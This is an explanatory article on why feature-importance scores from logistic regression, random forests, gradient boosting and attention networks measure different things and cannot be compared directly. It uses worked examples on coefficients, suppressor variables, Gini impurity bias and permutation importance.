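# Why feature-importance scores from different kinds of model cannot be compared directly, and how to read each one

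## What an importance score is and which questions it can answer

A feature importance score is a number that expresses how much one input, or feature, matters in a predictive model. In a medical model, the features might be age, blood pressure and a dozen laboratory values. Doctors use importance scores to check whether a risk model relies on sensible inputs, biologists use them to pick genes for the next experiment, and companies use them to decide which data are worth paying for. The methods in common use each define importance in their own way, so their scores measure different things.

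The differences start to matter when a study fits several kinds of model to one dataset and compares their lists of top features. Models that predict an outcome about equally well often produce different lists. *Association between blood transfusion and early mortality*, a study of patients on heart-lung support, used three models to predict death within 90 days. The AUC was 0.891 for logistic regression, 0.900 for a random forest and 0.909 for XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The forest's top feature was red-cell transfusion per day in hospital, while XGBoost's was the Charlson index, a summary of a patient's other illnesses.

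*A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* (Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues, 2024) ranked the 14 features of the Adult Census Income data, a standard test set for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, using XGBoost, the coefficients of a logistic regression and the attention weights of the paper's own network. Raieli and colleagues stress how well the three lists agree at the top and the bottom, and capital gain came first or second in all of them. But the feature "relationship", which records a person's role in the household, came first in XGBoost, tenth in the logistic regression and fifth in the attention network, so a reader can't tell from the lists alone whether household role matters.

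### How the models reach a prediction

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed number called its coefficient, adds up the products and a constant, and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the sum into a probability. Because the coefficients are the same for everybody, one more year of age shifts the sum by the same amount for a thirty-year-old and an eighty-year-old, whatever their blood pressure, unless the analyst adds terms for curves and interactions.

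A random forest consists of decision trees. Each tree sends a case through a series of yes-or-no tests (older than 65? blood sugar above some value?) to an end point, where the prediction is the share of training cases there that had the outcome. The forest grows hundreds of trees and averages their predictions. Each tree is grown on its own random draw from the training data, and each split can use only a few randomly chosen features. A forest easily captures thresholds and combinations of features. When two features carry nearly the same information, some trees will split on one and some on the other.

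Gradient boosting also uses trees, but builds them in sequence. An early tree gives a rough prediction. The algorithm then fits the next tree to the remaining errors, adds a small part of its output to the running total, and repeats this many times. Since each new tree only corrects remaining errors, later trees may make little use of a feature if earlier trees have already captured its information.

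An attention network is a neural network that computes non-negative weights for its inputs and multiplies the inputs, or internal representations of them, by those weights. TabNet, a well-known design for tables, does this in steps. According to *Genome-wide association studies of ischemic stroke based on interpretable machine learning*, each step produces a mask that sets the weights of many features to exactly zero, and only the remaining features contribute to the prediction at that step. Adding up a feature's masks over all steps gives its importance score. Unlike a regression coefficient, TabNet's weights can differ from case to case. The network also transforms the inputs after applying the mask, so a large weight does not necessarily mean a large effect on the output.

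### Kinds of score

A built-in score is one read from part of the model itself, such as its coefficients, tree splits or attention masks. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, which predicted deaths in hospital from diagnosis codes, the built-in score of a code was an odds ratio in the logistic regression, Gini importance in the random forest and gain in XGBoost. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system that trains several types of classifier on nucleotide sequences, comes with a warning that coefficients, gains and impurity reductions are different quantities in different units.

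Post-hoc methods leave the inside of the model alone and probe it through its inputs and outputs. Permutation importance, for instance, shuffles one column of the data and records how far the model's error rises, which works for any model at all. SHAP divides a single prediction into shares, one for each feature. (Usage varies. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, file tree scores and attention weights under "post-hoc" as well. For comparing models the useful line runs between scores that exist for one type of model only and scores that exist for all.)

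Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, compared built-in and post-hoc importance scores on text classification. Post-hoc methods tended to produce more similar lists for two models than built-in scores did, so part of the disagreement between built-in lists probably comes from the measures. But some also seems to come from the models, because with every method the lists of older models such as XGBoost resembled each other more than they resembled those of deep networks. Words are an unusual kind of feature, so the result may not carry over to tables of clinical measurements.

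An importance score can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering a whole dataset. Padmanabhan and colleagues illustrate local SHAP scores with a patient whose predicted risk is 15%, compared with an average of 10%. Age might account for +2 points of the difference, blood pressure for +4 and current medication for −1. A common way to get a global score is to average the absolute values of the local scores over all cases, as *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* does for genetic variants. This removes the signs, so a feature that adds 4 points to half of the predictions and subtracts 4 from the other half gets a global score of 4, the same as one that adds 4 points to every prediction.

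Regression coefficients keep their sign, so a reader can see whether higher values of a feature go with higher or lower risk. Impurity scores from trees do not show direction, as *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) points out, and neither do attention masks. Permutation importance can be negative, but that only means shuffling the feature happened to reduce the error, not that the feature lowers the risk.

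### Five things "important" can mean

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, ask what would make a feature irrelevant. They distinguish several senses of irrelevance, and a feature can be irrelevant in one sense but matter a good deal in another.

Marginal association means that a feature carries information about the outcome on its own. Someone who knows only that a house has seven rooms can guess its price better than someone who knows nothing about it. This is the sense of importance to use when screening a long list of candidate features, or when only one cheap measurement will be available.

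Conditional association means that the feature adds information when the others are already known. Once the buyer knows the floor area and the neighbourhood, the number of rooms may add very little. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) also uses house prices to argue that such a drop in importance is not in itself an error. The drop is right for someone who wants each feature's unique contribution, but wrong for someone who wants to know which features are useful predictors. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example, in which a doctor may ask which blood markers are associated with a disease, or whether one more marker needs to be measured when the other results are known. It adds that no score gives insight into both kinds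 of association at once. A feature can also have a stronger association conditionally than on its own. The colour of one sock doesn't help in guessing whether a pair matches, but it is decisive once the colour of the other is known.

A more practical question is how much predictive accuracy a model loses without a feature, such as how much worse forecasts get when a weather station's humidity sensor breaks. The answer depends on the type of model and on whether the forecasters keep using the old model with useless readings or train a new one without humidity. Suppose that electricity demand depends on how far the temperature is from 18 degrees, and that a linear model receives both the temperature and this distance. Without the distance, the model predicts much worse. The distance adds no information, since it can be calculated from the temperature, but it puts that information in a form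 a linear model can use. Raskutti and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same kind.

Functional dependence is a property of the prediction formula alone. If a driver fills in an online insurance form twice, changing only the postcode, and gets two different quotes, the formula depends on postcode. Showing this requires no accident statistics, and it holds even if the formula predicts badly.

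A feature has a causal effect if setting it to another value changes the outcome itself. A falling barometer is a good predictor of storms, and a forecasting model may rely on it heavily, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm. The paper on *xplainfi* (2026), a software package that computes importance scores, states that importance does not imply a causal effect. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a well-known medical case in which a model assigned a lower risk of complications to patients with asthma. The model did not account for the more aggressive care those patients typically received.

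Raskutti and colleagues also match methods to the senses of importance they measure. Correlation screening measures marginal association, the leave-one-out refit (training the model again without the feature) measures loss of accuracy, and gradient-based scores measure functional dependence. They find no single target for impurity importance, which is standard in most random forest software. It can reflect marginal association, conditional association, redundancy among the features and artifacts of how the algorithm picks its splits.

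### The model, the data and the world

Scores differ in what they describe, as well as in which sense of importance they measure. A score may describe the fitted model, which is the particular formula or set of trees that training produced. It may describe the data, meaning the associations among the recorded variables, both in the sample and in the population behind it. Or it may describe the process in the world that produced the data. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call studying the model for its own sake an audit, and using it to learn about a real phenomenon scientific inference. They complain that research on interpretation often conflates the two.

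The running example uses records from Portuguese schools. A linear model predicts a pupil's mathematics grade from their Portuguese grade, both on a scale of 0 to 20, and its coefficient is 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. If the linear model's assumptions hold, the coefficient means that, among pupils, one more point in Portuguese goes with about three quarters of a point more in mathematics. A neural network with all the available features predicts better, cutting the mean squared error on new cases from 16.0 to 8.9. But none of its individual weights corresponds to anything about pupils, so an analyst has to study the network as a whole.

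Three claims about the language grade are easy to confuse. The first is that the network predicts a higher mathematics grade when the language grade rises and the other inputs stay fixed. This is a claim about the model, and running the model is enough to check it. The second is that pupils with better language grades tend to have better mathematics grades, which is a claim about the data. The third is that extra language lessons would raise mathematics grades. This is a claim about the world, and neither the linear model nor the network supports it without further assumptions.

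Of the five senses of importance, functional dependence describes the model, marginal and conditional association describe the data, and causal effects describe the world. Loss of accuracy depends on both the model and the data. A score computed from a model is informative about the data only to the extent that the model approximates the process that generated them. Ewald and colleagues therefore recommend using such scores to draw conclusions about the data mainly when the model has small errors on new cases.

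### Measure, model or chance

The claim to test is that two importance lists may differ because of the measure, the model or chance, and that the lists alone do not show which.

Changing the importance measure alone can change how features rank. Ewald and colleagues describe a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals from 731 days of records and explains 90% of the variance on test data. They ranked its features by permutation importance and by the leave-one-out refit. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since records began are in the top six under both measures, but their ranks differ. The data and the learning algorithm were the same, so the change of measure is the obvious explanation, though refitting a forest also adds a little randomness.

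Many different models may fit one dataset about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity produce different lists of important genes. Each list can still be a correct description of its own model. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) concludes that whoever picks the model to report also picks the explanation, without losing accuracy.

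Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, distinguish a feature's importance in the population, its importance in the fitted model, and the estimate of that second importance from a limited test sample. The last two depend partly on chance, because a different training sample would have produced a somewhat different model, and a different test sample would have produced a different estimate for the same model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object to the habit of simply keeping the highest-ranked features because it ignores this randomness.

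Published comparisons tend to settle on one explanation without testing it. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared the Gini scores of a random forest with the coefficients of a logistic regression on 1,189 heart patients, and attributed the differences in ranking to how the two models encode relationships. *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism* instead suggests that the forest's way of scoring features may explain why a central line (a catheter in a large vein) was the top predictor of blood clots in logistic regression and XGBoost but missing from the forest's top ten. In both studies, the forest and the regression differed in model and measure at once, so either explanation could be right. Separating the two explanations would require comparing several measures on one model and one measure on several models, and refitting the models to see how much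 the ranks vary between fits.

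## What a regression coefficient measures

The regression side of such comparisons usually consists of coefficients. With two features, a linear regression computes

prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

and b₁ is the amount by which the prediction changes when x₁ rises by one unit and x₂ stays the same. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for a widely used Python library, works through an example with the wages of 534 American workers surveyed in 1985. The model has ten features and predicts the base-10 logarithm of the hourly wage, so its coefficients act as multipliers. Education has a coefficient of 0.055 per year. Ten to the power 0.055 is about 1.13, so the predicted wage is 13% higher for each extra year of schooling if the other features stay the same. (The tutorial gives the coefficient in dollars per hour, which overlooks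 the logarithm.)

Holding the other features constant can even reverse the sign of an association. In a simple plot, wages rise with age, but in the model age has a coefficient of −0.031, or about 7% less pay per year of age. The plot shows a marginal association, while the coefficient compares workers of different ages who have the same schooling and work experience. The data contain hardly any such workers. In the five records that the tutorial prints, experience is exactly age minus years of schooling minus six, and the averages for all 534 workers fit that rule closely. Someone a year older with the same schooling will normally also have another year of experience. Adding the coefficients for age (−0.031) and experience (+0.035) gives a wage about 1% higher, which agrees with the direction of the plot.

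Logistic regression computes the same kind of sum, but the result is the log-odds of the outcome. The odds are the probability that the outcome occurs divided by the probability that it does not, so a risk of 80% means odds of 4. Each one-unit increase in a feature with coefficient b adds b to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^b, the odds ratio. A coefficient of 0.69 therefore doubles the odds, whatever the starting risk. But doubling the odds raises a risk of 10% to 18%, one of 50% to 67%, and one of 90% to 95%, so the same coefficient can mean quite different changes in risk.

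### Units and standardisation

A coefficient is an amount per unit, so its size depends on the unit. The largest raw coefficient in the wage model is −0.117, for not being a union member. The coefficient for age is much smaller, at −0.031 per year. If the survey had recorded age in decades, the age coefficient would have been −0.31, much larger than the one for union membership, but every prediction would have been the same.

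The usual fix is to multiply each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation. The resulting standardised coefficient is the change in the prediction when the feature rises by one standard deviation, and it is the same whether age is measured in years or decades. The table gives standardised coefficients for four features, using standard deviations across all 534 workers.

| Feature | Raw coefficient | Standard deviation | Standardised coefficient |
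|---|---|---|---|
| Not a union member | −0.117 | 0.38 | −0.045 |
| Education (years) | 0.055 | 2.6 | 0.143 |
| Experience (years) | 0.035 | 12.4 | 0.433 |
| Age (years) | −0.031 | 11.7 | −0.362 |

Union membership drops from first to last of the four. Standardising removes the arbitrary choice of unit, but it makes each coefficient depend on how much the variable varies in the sample. Suppose that in two hospitals each extra point on a severity score adds 0.1 to the log-odds of death. One hospital admits all kinds of patients, with a standard deviation of 8 in their scores. The other admits only severe cases, with a standard deviation of 3. The standardised coefficients are 0.8 and 0.3, although an extra point has the same effect on the log-odds in both hospitals.

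The standard deviation of a yes-or-no feature depends on how common the feature is. It is 0.5 for a condition that half the patients have and only 0.1 for a condition that one in a hundred has. If the rare condition multiplies the odds of death by 8 and the common one multiplies them by 1.6, the rare condition gets a standardised coefficient of about 0.21, slightly below the common one's 0.24. That order may suit someone who wants to know what separates patients across a whole population, but it is a poor guide for a doctor whose patient has the rare condition.

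Standardising also can't give meaning to a unit that had none. *Machine Learning for Predicting 12-Month Survival after Liver Transplantation* (de Oliveira, Leal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 7,098 transplants in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. In its logistic regression, the largest standardised coefficient, −0.319, belongs to MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease. An increase of one standard deviation in MELD multiplies the predicted odds of survival by 0.73. Diagnosis comes fourth with −0.192, but the model received diagnoses as numeric codes, so "one unit more diagnosis" does not describe any patient. De Oliveira and colleagues warn against reading the codes as a biological gradient, and against directly comparing these coefficients with the SHAP values they report for their tree models.

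### Why odds ratios shift without confounding

In linear regression, leaving out a feature changes another feature's coefficient only if the two are correlated. In logistic regression, it can change the coefficient even if they are uncorrelated. For example, suppose two groups of equal size have the same share of people with some exposure. In the first group, the risk is 0.5 without the exposure and 0.8 with it, so the odds go from 1 to 4. In the second, the risk is 0.2 without it and 0.5 with it, so the odds go from 0.25 to 1. The odds ratio is 4 in both groups. If the model leaves out group membership, the risks average to 0.35 without the exposure and 0.65 with it, which gives an odds ratio of about 3.45.

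An analyst who doesn't know about the groups sees only the average risks, 0.35 without the exposure and 0.65 with it. The odds are 0.54 and 1.86, and their ratio is 3.45. The exposure's logistic coefficient is 1.39 if the model includes group and 1.24 if it does not. Group is not a confounder, because exposure is equally common in both groups, and the difference in risk is 0.30 both within each group and in the pooled data. The odds ratio changes because odds are a curved function of risk, so the odds ratio calculated from the average risks differs from the one within each group.

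Both ratios are correct. The ratio of 4 compares an exposed and an unexposed person from the same group, and 3.45 compares exposed with unexposed people in the population as a whole.

Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, shows the same shift in artificial data on university entry. IQ and sex both affect entry, but they are uncorrelated with each other. Adding sex to the model raises the coefficient of IQ from 0.80 to 0.99, and its odds ratio from 2.24 to 2.69. To explain why, Mood imagines a hidden propensity behind the yes-or-no outcome. It is a sum of the features' effects and a random error, and the outcome occurs when it is above zero. The data contain no information about the scale of this propensity, so logistic regression sets the variance of the error to 3.29 by convention. When a feature is missing from the model, its effect becomes part of the error. The true error variance is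 now larger, but the model still sets it to 3.29, which shrinks the whole scale and all the coefficients with it. If β₁ and β₂ are the true effects of two uncorrelated features and the model leaves out x₂, the coefficient of x₁ is approximately

b₁ = β₁ × √3.29 / √(3.29 + β₂² × variance of x₂)

Mood checked the formula on 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 cases each, with a true coefficient of 1. Leaving out an unrelated feature with a coefficient of 0.5, 1 or 2 lowered the average estimate to 0.95, 0.84 or 0.61. The formula gives 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67, slightly understating the shrinkage because the combined error no longer has the shape that logistic regression assumes.

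Omitting a feature that is unrelated to the others shrinks all of a model's coefficients together, so their importance ranking within that model stays the same. Comparing coefficients between models is less safe. If the coefficient of age rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a blood test is added, leaving out the test may have hidden part of the effect of age, or the model may simply predict better than before. A fall is more informative, because better prediction alone can only push coefficients away from zero. Coefficients for the same features fitted in two hospitals are also hard to compare, because unmeasured factors may matter more in one hospital than in the other.

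One remedy is the average marginal effect. For each case, the analyst multiplies the coefficient by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, to get the slope of the risk curve at that point, then averages the slopes over all cases. In another of Mood's artificial datasets, adding an unrelated feature raised a coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01, but the average marginal effect barely changed, from 0.143 to 0.142. An ordinary linear regression on the zero-or-one outcome also gave 0.143. But the slope for a case with average feature values, which software also reports, rose from 0.157 to 0.251, so switching to probabilities isn't enough by itself. Average marginal effects still change when the missing feature is correlated with the others, and a single average doesn't show that risk changes more for some people than for others.

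### Correlated features, penalties and p-values

Suppose that x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and that the correct prediction is 3x₁. Coefficients of 3 and 0 give that prediction, and so do 1 and 2, or 10 and −7. The data determine only the sum of the two coefficients. With near copies, there is a unique best fit, but how it divides the sum depends on small chance variations in the sample. Age and experience have this problem in the wage model. The scikit-learn tutorial fitted the model 25 times, each time on a different four-fifths of the workers. In some fits experience had a positive coefficient and age a negative one, and in others the signs were reversed. Once the tutorial dropped age from the model, the coefficient of experience varied much less. The high standardised values of these two features in the table are therefore less reliable than they look.

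Many studies add a penalty on large coefficients, which makes the fit more stable and often improves predictions for new cases. The L2 penalty, used in ridge regression, is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. For the two copies, it favours an even split, because 1.5² + 1.5² is 4.5 while 3² + 0² is 9. The L1 penalty, used in the lasso, is proportional to the sum of the absolute values. That sum is 3 for both splits, so the L1 penalty doesn't favour either. With near copies, the lasso tends to keep whichever fits the sample slightly better and set the other to exactly zero. If one of two similar blood tests is at the top of a lasso list and the other is at zero, the zero doesn't show that the second test is uninformative.

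Penalties also distort the coefficients of features that have no near copy. If all the features are uncorrelated and standardised, the L2 penalty shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion, and the L1 penalty shrinks each by the same amount, stopping at zero. Coefficients of 3, 1 and 0.4 might become 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2 under L2 and 2.5, 0.5 and 0 under L1. With a penalty, the features' units also affect the predictions. A distance in kilometres needs a coefficient a thousand times larger than the same distance in metres, so its penalty is much larger. Analysts therefore normally standardise the features before fitting a penalised model.

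The transplant study may contain a case of splitting. Procurement time and total ischaemia time (how long the organ went without blood supply) rank ninth and tenth in the logistic regression, with the same coefficient of −0.1154. An L2 penalty gives identical columns equal coefficients. If these two columns are identical, their combined coefficient is −0.23, and time without blood supply would rank second, ahead of the recipient's height at 0.20.

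Some studies rank features by p-value instead. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true coefficient were zero. It depends on the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error, and the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. In a linear regression with a standardised feature and outcome, a coefficient of 0.02 is negligible for most purposes. With 1,000 cases, its standard error is about 0.03 and its p-value about 0.5. With 100,000 cases, the same coefficient has a standard error of about 0.003 and a p-value far below one in a million. De Oliveira and colleagues make this point about their own data, in which 24 of 77 features differed significantly between patients who survived the year and patients who did not.

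Correlation between two features increases the standard errors of their coefficients. A correlation of 0.9 more than doubles them, and 0.99 multiplies them by about seven. Two strong predictors can therefore both look insignificant because they carry much of the same information.

### Suppressors

A coefficient can also be large when the feature has no association with the outcome. Suppose the outcome is z, and d is a disturbance independent of z. Let the two features be x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d. Since x₁ − x₂ = z, a linear model with coefficients of 1 and −1 predicts the outcome perfectly. x₂ is as important as x₁ if judged by the size of its coefficient, but x₂ alone carries no information about the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

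The coefficient of −1 on x₂ is correct. If z and d vary equally, x₁ alone explains half of the variance in the outcome and adding x₂ explains the other half, so a model meant for prediction should include x₂. But the coefficient does not show that x₂ is correlated with the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a nonzero coefficient. A clinician who sees that coefficient may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

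*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a constructed example in which the suppressor gets the larger coefficient. Two sensors record brain activity under two conditions, and only the first sensor's signal differs between them. In the sample, the first sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the conditions and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second sensor, the suppressor, twice the weight of the first.

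*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that explains the factor of two. In a two-feature problem like this one, the suppressor's weight divided by the other weight equals minus the covariance of the noise in the two features, divided by the variance of the suppressor. In the sensor example the covariance is −0.30 and the variance is 0.15, so the ratio is +2. The suppressor's weight reflects only how the noise is shared. Standardising helps somewhat because the second sensor varies less, but the weights are still about 1.8 and 0.8.

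Penalties do not solve the problem either. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 sensors, only some of which picked up the signal, and correlated the weights of a logistic regression with the true strength of the signal at each sensor. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. All three versions put large weights on a patch of sensors that contained a disturbance and no signal. Those weights were so stable across simulated datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

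### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose a correction, now known as the Haufe transformation, which multiplies the vector of weights by the covariance matrix of the features. In the example with z and d, let both have a variance of 1. Then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. With weights of 1 and −1, the new values are

x₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

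x₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

Haufe and colleagues call the result an activation pattern. Each of its values is the covariance between one feature and the model's output, and the suppressor's value is zero. In the simulation with 64 sensors, the patterns correlated with the true signal strengths at 0.96 to 0.99, whichever penalty the model used.

The weights show how to combine the measurements to recover the outcome, which is what the builder of a brain-controlled wheelchair needs. For a surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut, the pattern matters more, because it shows which measurements contain the recovered signal.

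The transformation replaces conditional association with marginal association. For ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear regression, the replacement is complete. The least-squares weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the covariances between features and outcome, so multiplying by the covariance matrix cancels the inverse and leaves only those covariances. An analyst could have computed them one feature at a time without fitting a model, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. With penalised or logistic models, the equivalence is only approximate. A pattern also doesn't show whether a feature's information is unique, so ten copies of one blood test would all score equally high.

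A pattern also depends on the units of each feature, because a covariance depends on the feature's scale. This doesn't matter when the features are sensors that all record the same quantity. For a table with age, blood pressure and weight, dividing each covariance by the feature's standard deviation makes the values comparable, and the result is proportional to the correlation between each feature and the model's output. If the output recovers the outcome poorly, the pattern partly describes noise, so Haufe and colleagues advise checking the model's accuracy before interpreting the pattern.

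Even studies that apply the transformation can interpret the resulting pattern as if it were the weights. In *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, Angrick, Ottenhoff and colleagues (2021) turned one volunteer's brain signals into audible, though not yet intelligible, speech. They applied the transformation to their linear classifiers and concluded that the decoding relies mainly on frontal areas. The pattern supports only the claim that the decoded signal is present in the frontal recordings. Determining which electrodes the classifiers rely on would require examining the weights.

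The wage model predicts an hourly wage about 31% higher for union members than for non-members who are alike in the other recorded features. This does not show that union membership matters more for wages than education, even though its raw coefficient is twice as large. It gives even less support to the causal claim that joining a union would raise a worker's pay by 31%.

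## What tree scores and permutation importance measure

Trees have no coefficients, so their built-in scores come from their splits. Suppose that a node (a point where a tree divides its cases) holds 10 patients who died and 10 who survived. The usual measure of how mixed a node is, the Gini impurity, is one minus the sum of the squared class shares:

1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5

The tree now splits on age. Among the older patients, 8 died and 2 survived, and among the younger ones, 2 died and 8 survived. Each new node has an impurity of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. The split lowers the average impurity from 0.5 to 0.32, so age gets a credit of 0.18.

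The algorithm weights this credit by the node's share of the data. If the tree has 200 training cases, the node holds a tenth of them, and the split adds 0.018 to the score for age. The impurity importance of age is the sum of these amounts over all the nodes that split on age, averaged over the trees:

importance = average over trees of Σ (cases in node / all cases) × (impurity of node − average impurity of its two parts)

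The average impurity of the two parts gives more weight to the larger part. For a numerical outcome, such as days in hospital, variance replaces Gini impurity. Many programs then divide each score by the total so that the scores sum to one, as *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) does.

A score of 0.3 is then a share of the total reduction, and it does not measure how well the forest predicts. If a tree keeps splitting until every end point contains only one class, the reductions add up to the impurity at the top of the tree. With equal numbers of deaths and survivors, this total is 0.5 even if every feature is a column of random numbers.

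### Gain and split counts

XGBoost scores its splits by gain, the reduction in the model's training loss. For a yes-or-no outcome, the calculation starts from the remaining errors, meaning each outcome (1 or 0) minus its predicted probability. Suppose the 20 patients above all have a predicted risk of 0.5. The errors of the older patients add up to 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3, those of the younger patients to −3, and those of the whole node to 0. Apart from penalty terms, the gain is

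½ × (3²/2.5 + 3²/2.5 − 0²/5) = 3.6

where each denominator is the sum of p(1 − p) over the patients concerned, and p is the predicted risk. If earlier trees have already moved the predictions to 0.8 for the older patients and 0.2 for the younger ones, the errors in each group cancel out (8 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0), and the same split has a gain of zero. In a random forest it would earn 0.18 every time, because each tree starts afresh.

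Even the word "gain" has two meanings. In XGBoost's R package, it is a feature's share of the total gain of all splits. In ELI5, a Python library for inspecting models, it is the feature's average gain per split. Suppose a model uses only two features, one in a single split with a gain of 100 and the other in 50 splits with a gain of 10 each. The second feature has 83% of the total gain, but the first has the higher average.

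Split counts, which XGBoost's R package calls "Frequency" and ELI5 calls "weight", don't measure how much each split improves the model. A split that divides 10,000 patients counts as much as one that divides five. A yes-or-no feature can also appear only once on any path from the top of a tree to an end point, while age can appear many times. Google's teaching material on decision forests warns against comparing one feature's summed split scores with another feature's number of nodes.

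### The advantage of having many values

At each node, the algorithm tries every possible cut on every available feature and keeps the best. An unordered feature with two categories allows one cut, one with four allows seven, and one with twenty allows 524,287. The more cuts a feature allows, the more likely one of them is to look good by chance. Impurity importance then scores the chosen cut on the same training data used to choose it.

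Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured the effect in simulated datasets of 120 cases with a yes-or-no outcome. One feature was continuous, and the other four had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, none of the five was related to the outcome, so a fair measure would have scored them equally. Averaged over 1,000 datasets, Gini importance gave much higher scores to the continuous feature and the features with many categories. In the second experiment, the two-category feature was informative: the outcome occurred in 30% of cases in one category and 70% in the other. Its average score was only slightly higher than in the first experiment, and Gini importance did not identify it as informative.

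More data does not fix the problem. *Just add noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) proves that when no feature is informative, the share of impurity importance that goes to continuous features approaches 100% as the sample grows, provided the trees have limited depth and no very small nodes. The paper also analyses an outcome that is the sum of a continuous feature, a two-valued feature and random noise, each with a variance of 1. The two features matter equally, but in fully grown trees the continuous feature's score approaches 2/3 and the two-valued feature's approaches 1/3. Once a tree has split on the two-valued feature, that feature is constant in both parts and cannot be used again. All further splits use the continuous feature, so the impurity reduction from fitting the noise is added to its score.

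Their remedy is to add a random number to every value of a categorical feature, small enough that the categories don't overlap. The feature then allows as many cuts as a continuous one, and both scores in the example approach 1/2. In simulations with 25 continuous and 25 two-valued features, Li and Melikechi computed the chance that a randomly chosen informative feature outranked a randomly chosen uninformative one. In the simplest setting, the added noise raised this chance from 0.80 to 0.94 for random forests but changed it little for XGBoost, from 0.86 to 0.84.

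Li and Melikechi then predicted 18-month survival for 306 bladder cancer patients from 425 features, nearly all of them continuous measurements of small RNA molecules. Cancer stage, an established predictor with three levels, had a median rank of 36 in ordinary random forests and 1 after the correction. Nobody knows the true ranking in these data, so they ran a more telling test on seven other datasets, adding a shuffled copy of every column. In a dataset of 41 chemical properties, a selection procedure based on ordinary forest scores picked an average of 14.7 of the 41 useless copies, all of them continuous, but picked none after the correction.

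The added noise gives all features the same chance of receiving undeserved credit, but it does not remove that credit. In the example with two equal features, each score of 1/2 still includes half of the noise. Other corrections change how the trees or the scores are computed. Conditional inference forests use a statistical test to choose the feature before they choose where to cut, and out-of-bag corrections recompute each reduction in impurity on cases that the tree did not use in training. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) introduces a corrected Gini score that takes hardly longer to compute than the original. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that global SHAP scores for trees can have a similar bias, so switching to SHAP may not solve the problem.

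### Duplicated features in forests and in boosting

Suppose a blood test has an impurity importance of 0.30 in a random forest, and an analyst adds an exact copy of its column. The forest splits sometimes on one column and sometimes on the other, so each gets roughly 0.15. The test may fall several places in the ranking, even though the copy adds no information.

In boosting, every column is usually available at every split. Two exact copies therefore always tie, and if the program settles ties by column order, the first copy gets the whole score and the second gets zero. With near copies, the one that fits the training data slightly better tends to be chosen for the early splits, leaving little error for the other to correct. Boosting thus tends to concentrate credit on one copy, as an L1 penalty does, rather than share it between them, as an L2 penalty does. However, boosting programs can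 also draw random subsets of columns, which spreads the credit.

A forest and a boosted model can therefore rank the same blood test very differently even when its information is equally useful to both. Adding up each model's scores for columns that measure nearly the same thing makes the rankings easier to reconcile.

### Permutation importance

Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), introduced permutation importance, which takes four steps:

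1. Compute the model's average error on a set of cases.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among the cases and leave everything else in place.
3. Compute the average error of the same model, without retraining, on the shuffled data.
4. Subtract the first error from the second, repeat with new shuffles, and average the results.

As a formula, with f for the model, L for the loss (the measure of error) and x̃ᵢ for case i with its shuffled value,

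importance = (1/n) Σ [L(yᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that in a linear regression, a feature's expected permutation importance, measured by squared error on the training data, is twice the square of its standardised coefficient. In the wage model, the standardised coefficient of experience is about three times that of education (0.433 against 0.143), so its permutation importance is about nine times as large. A bar chart of the permutation scores would make education look much less important than a chart of the coefficients would, although both describe the same model.

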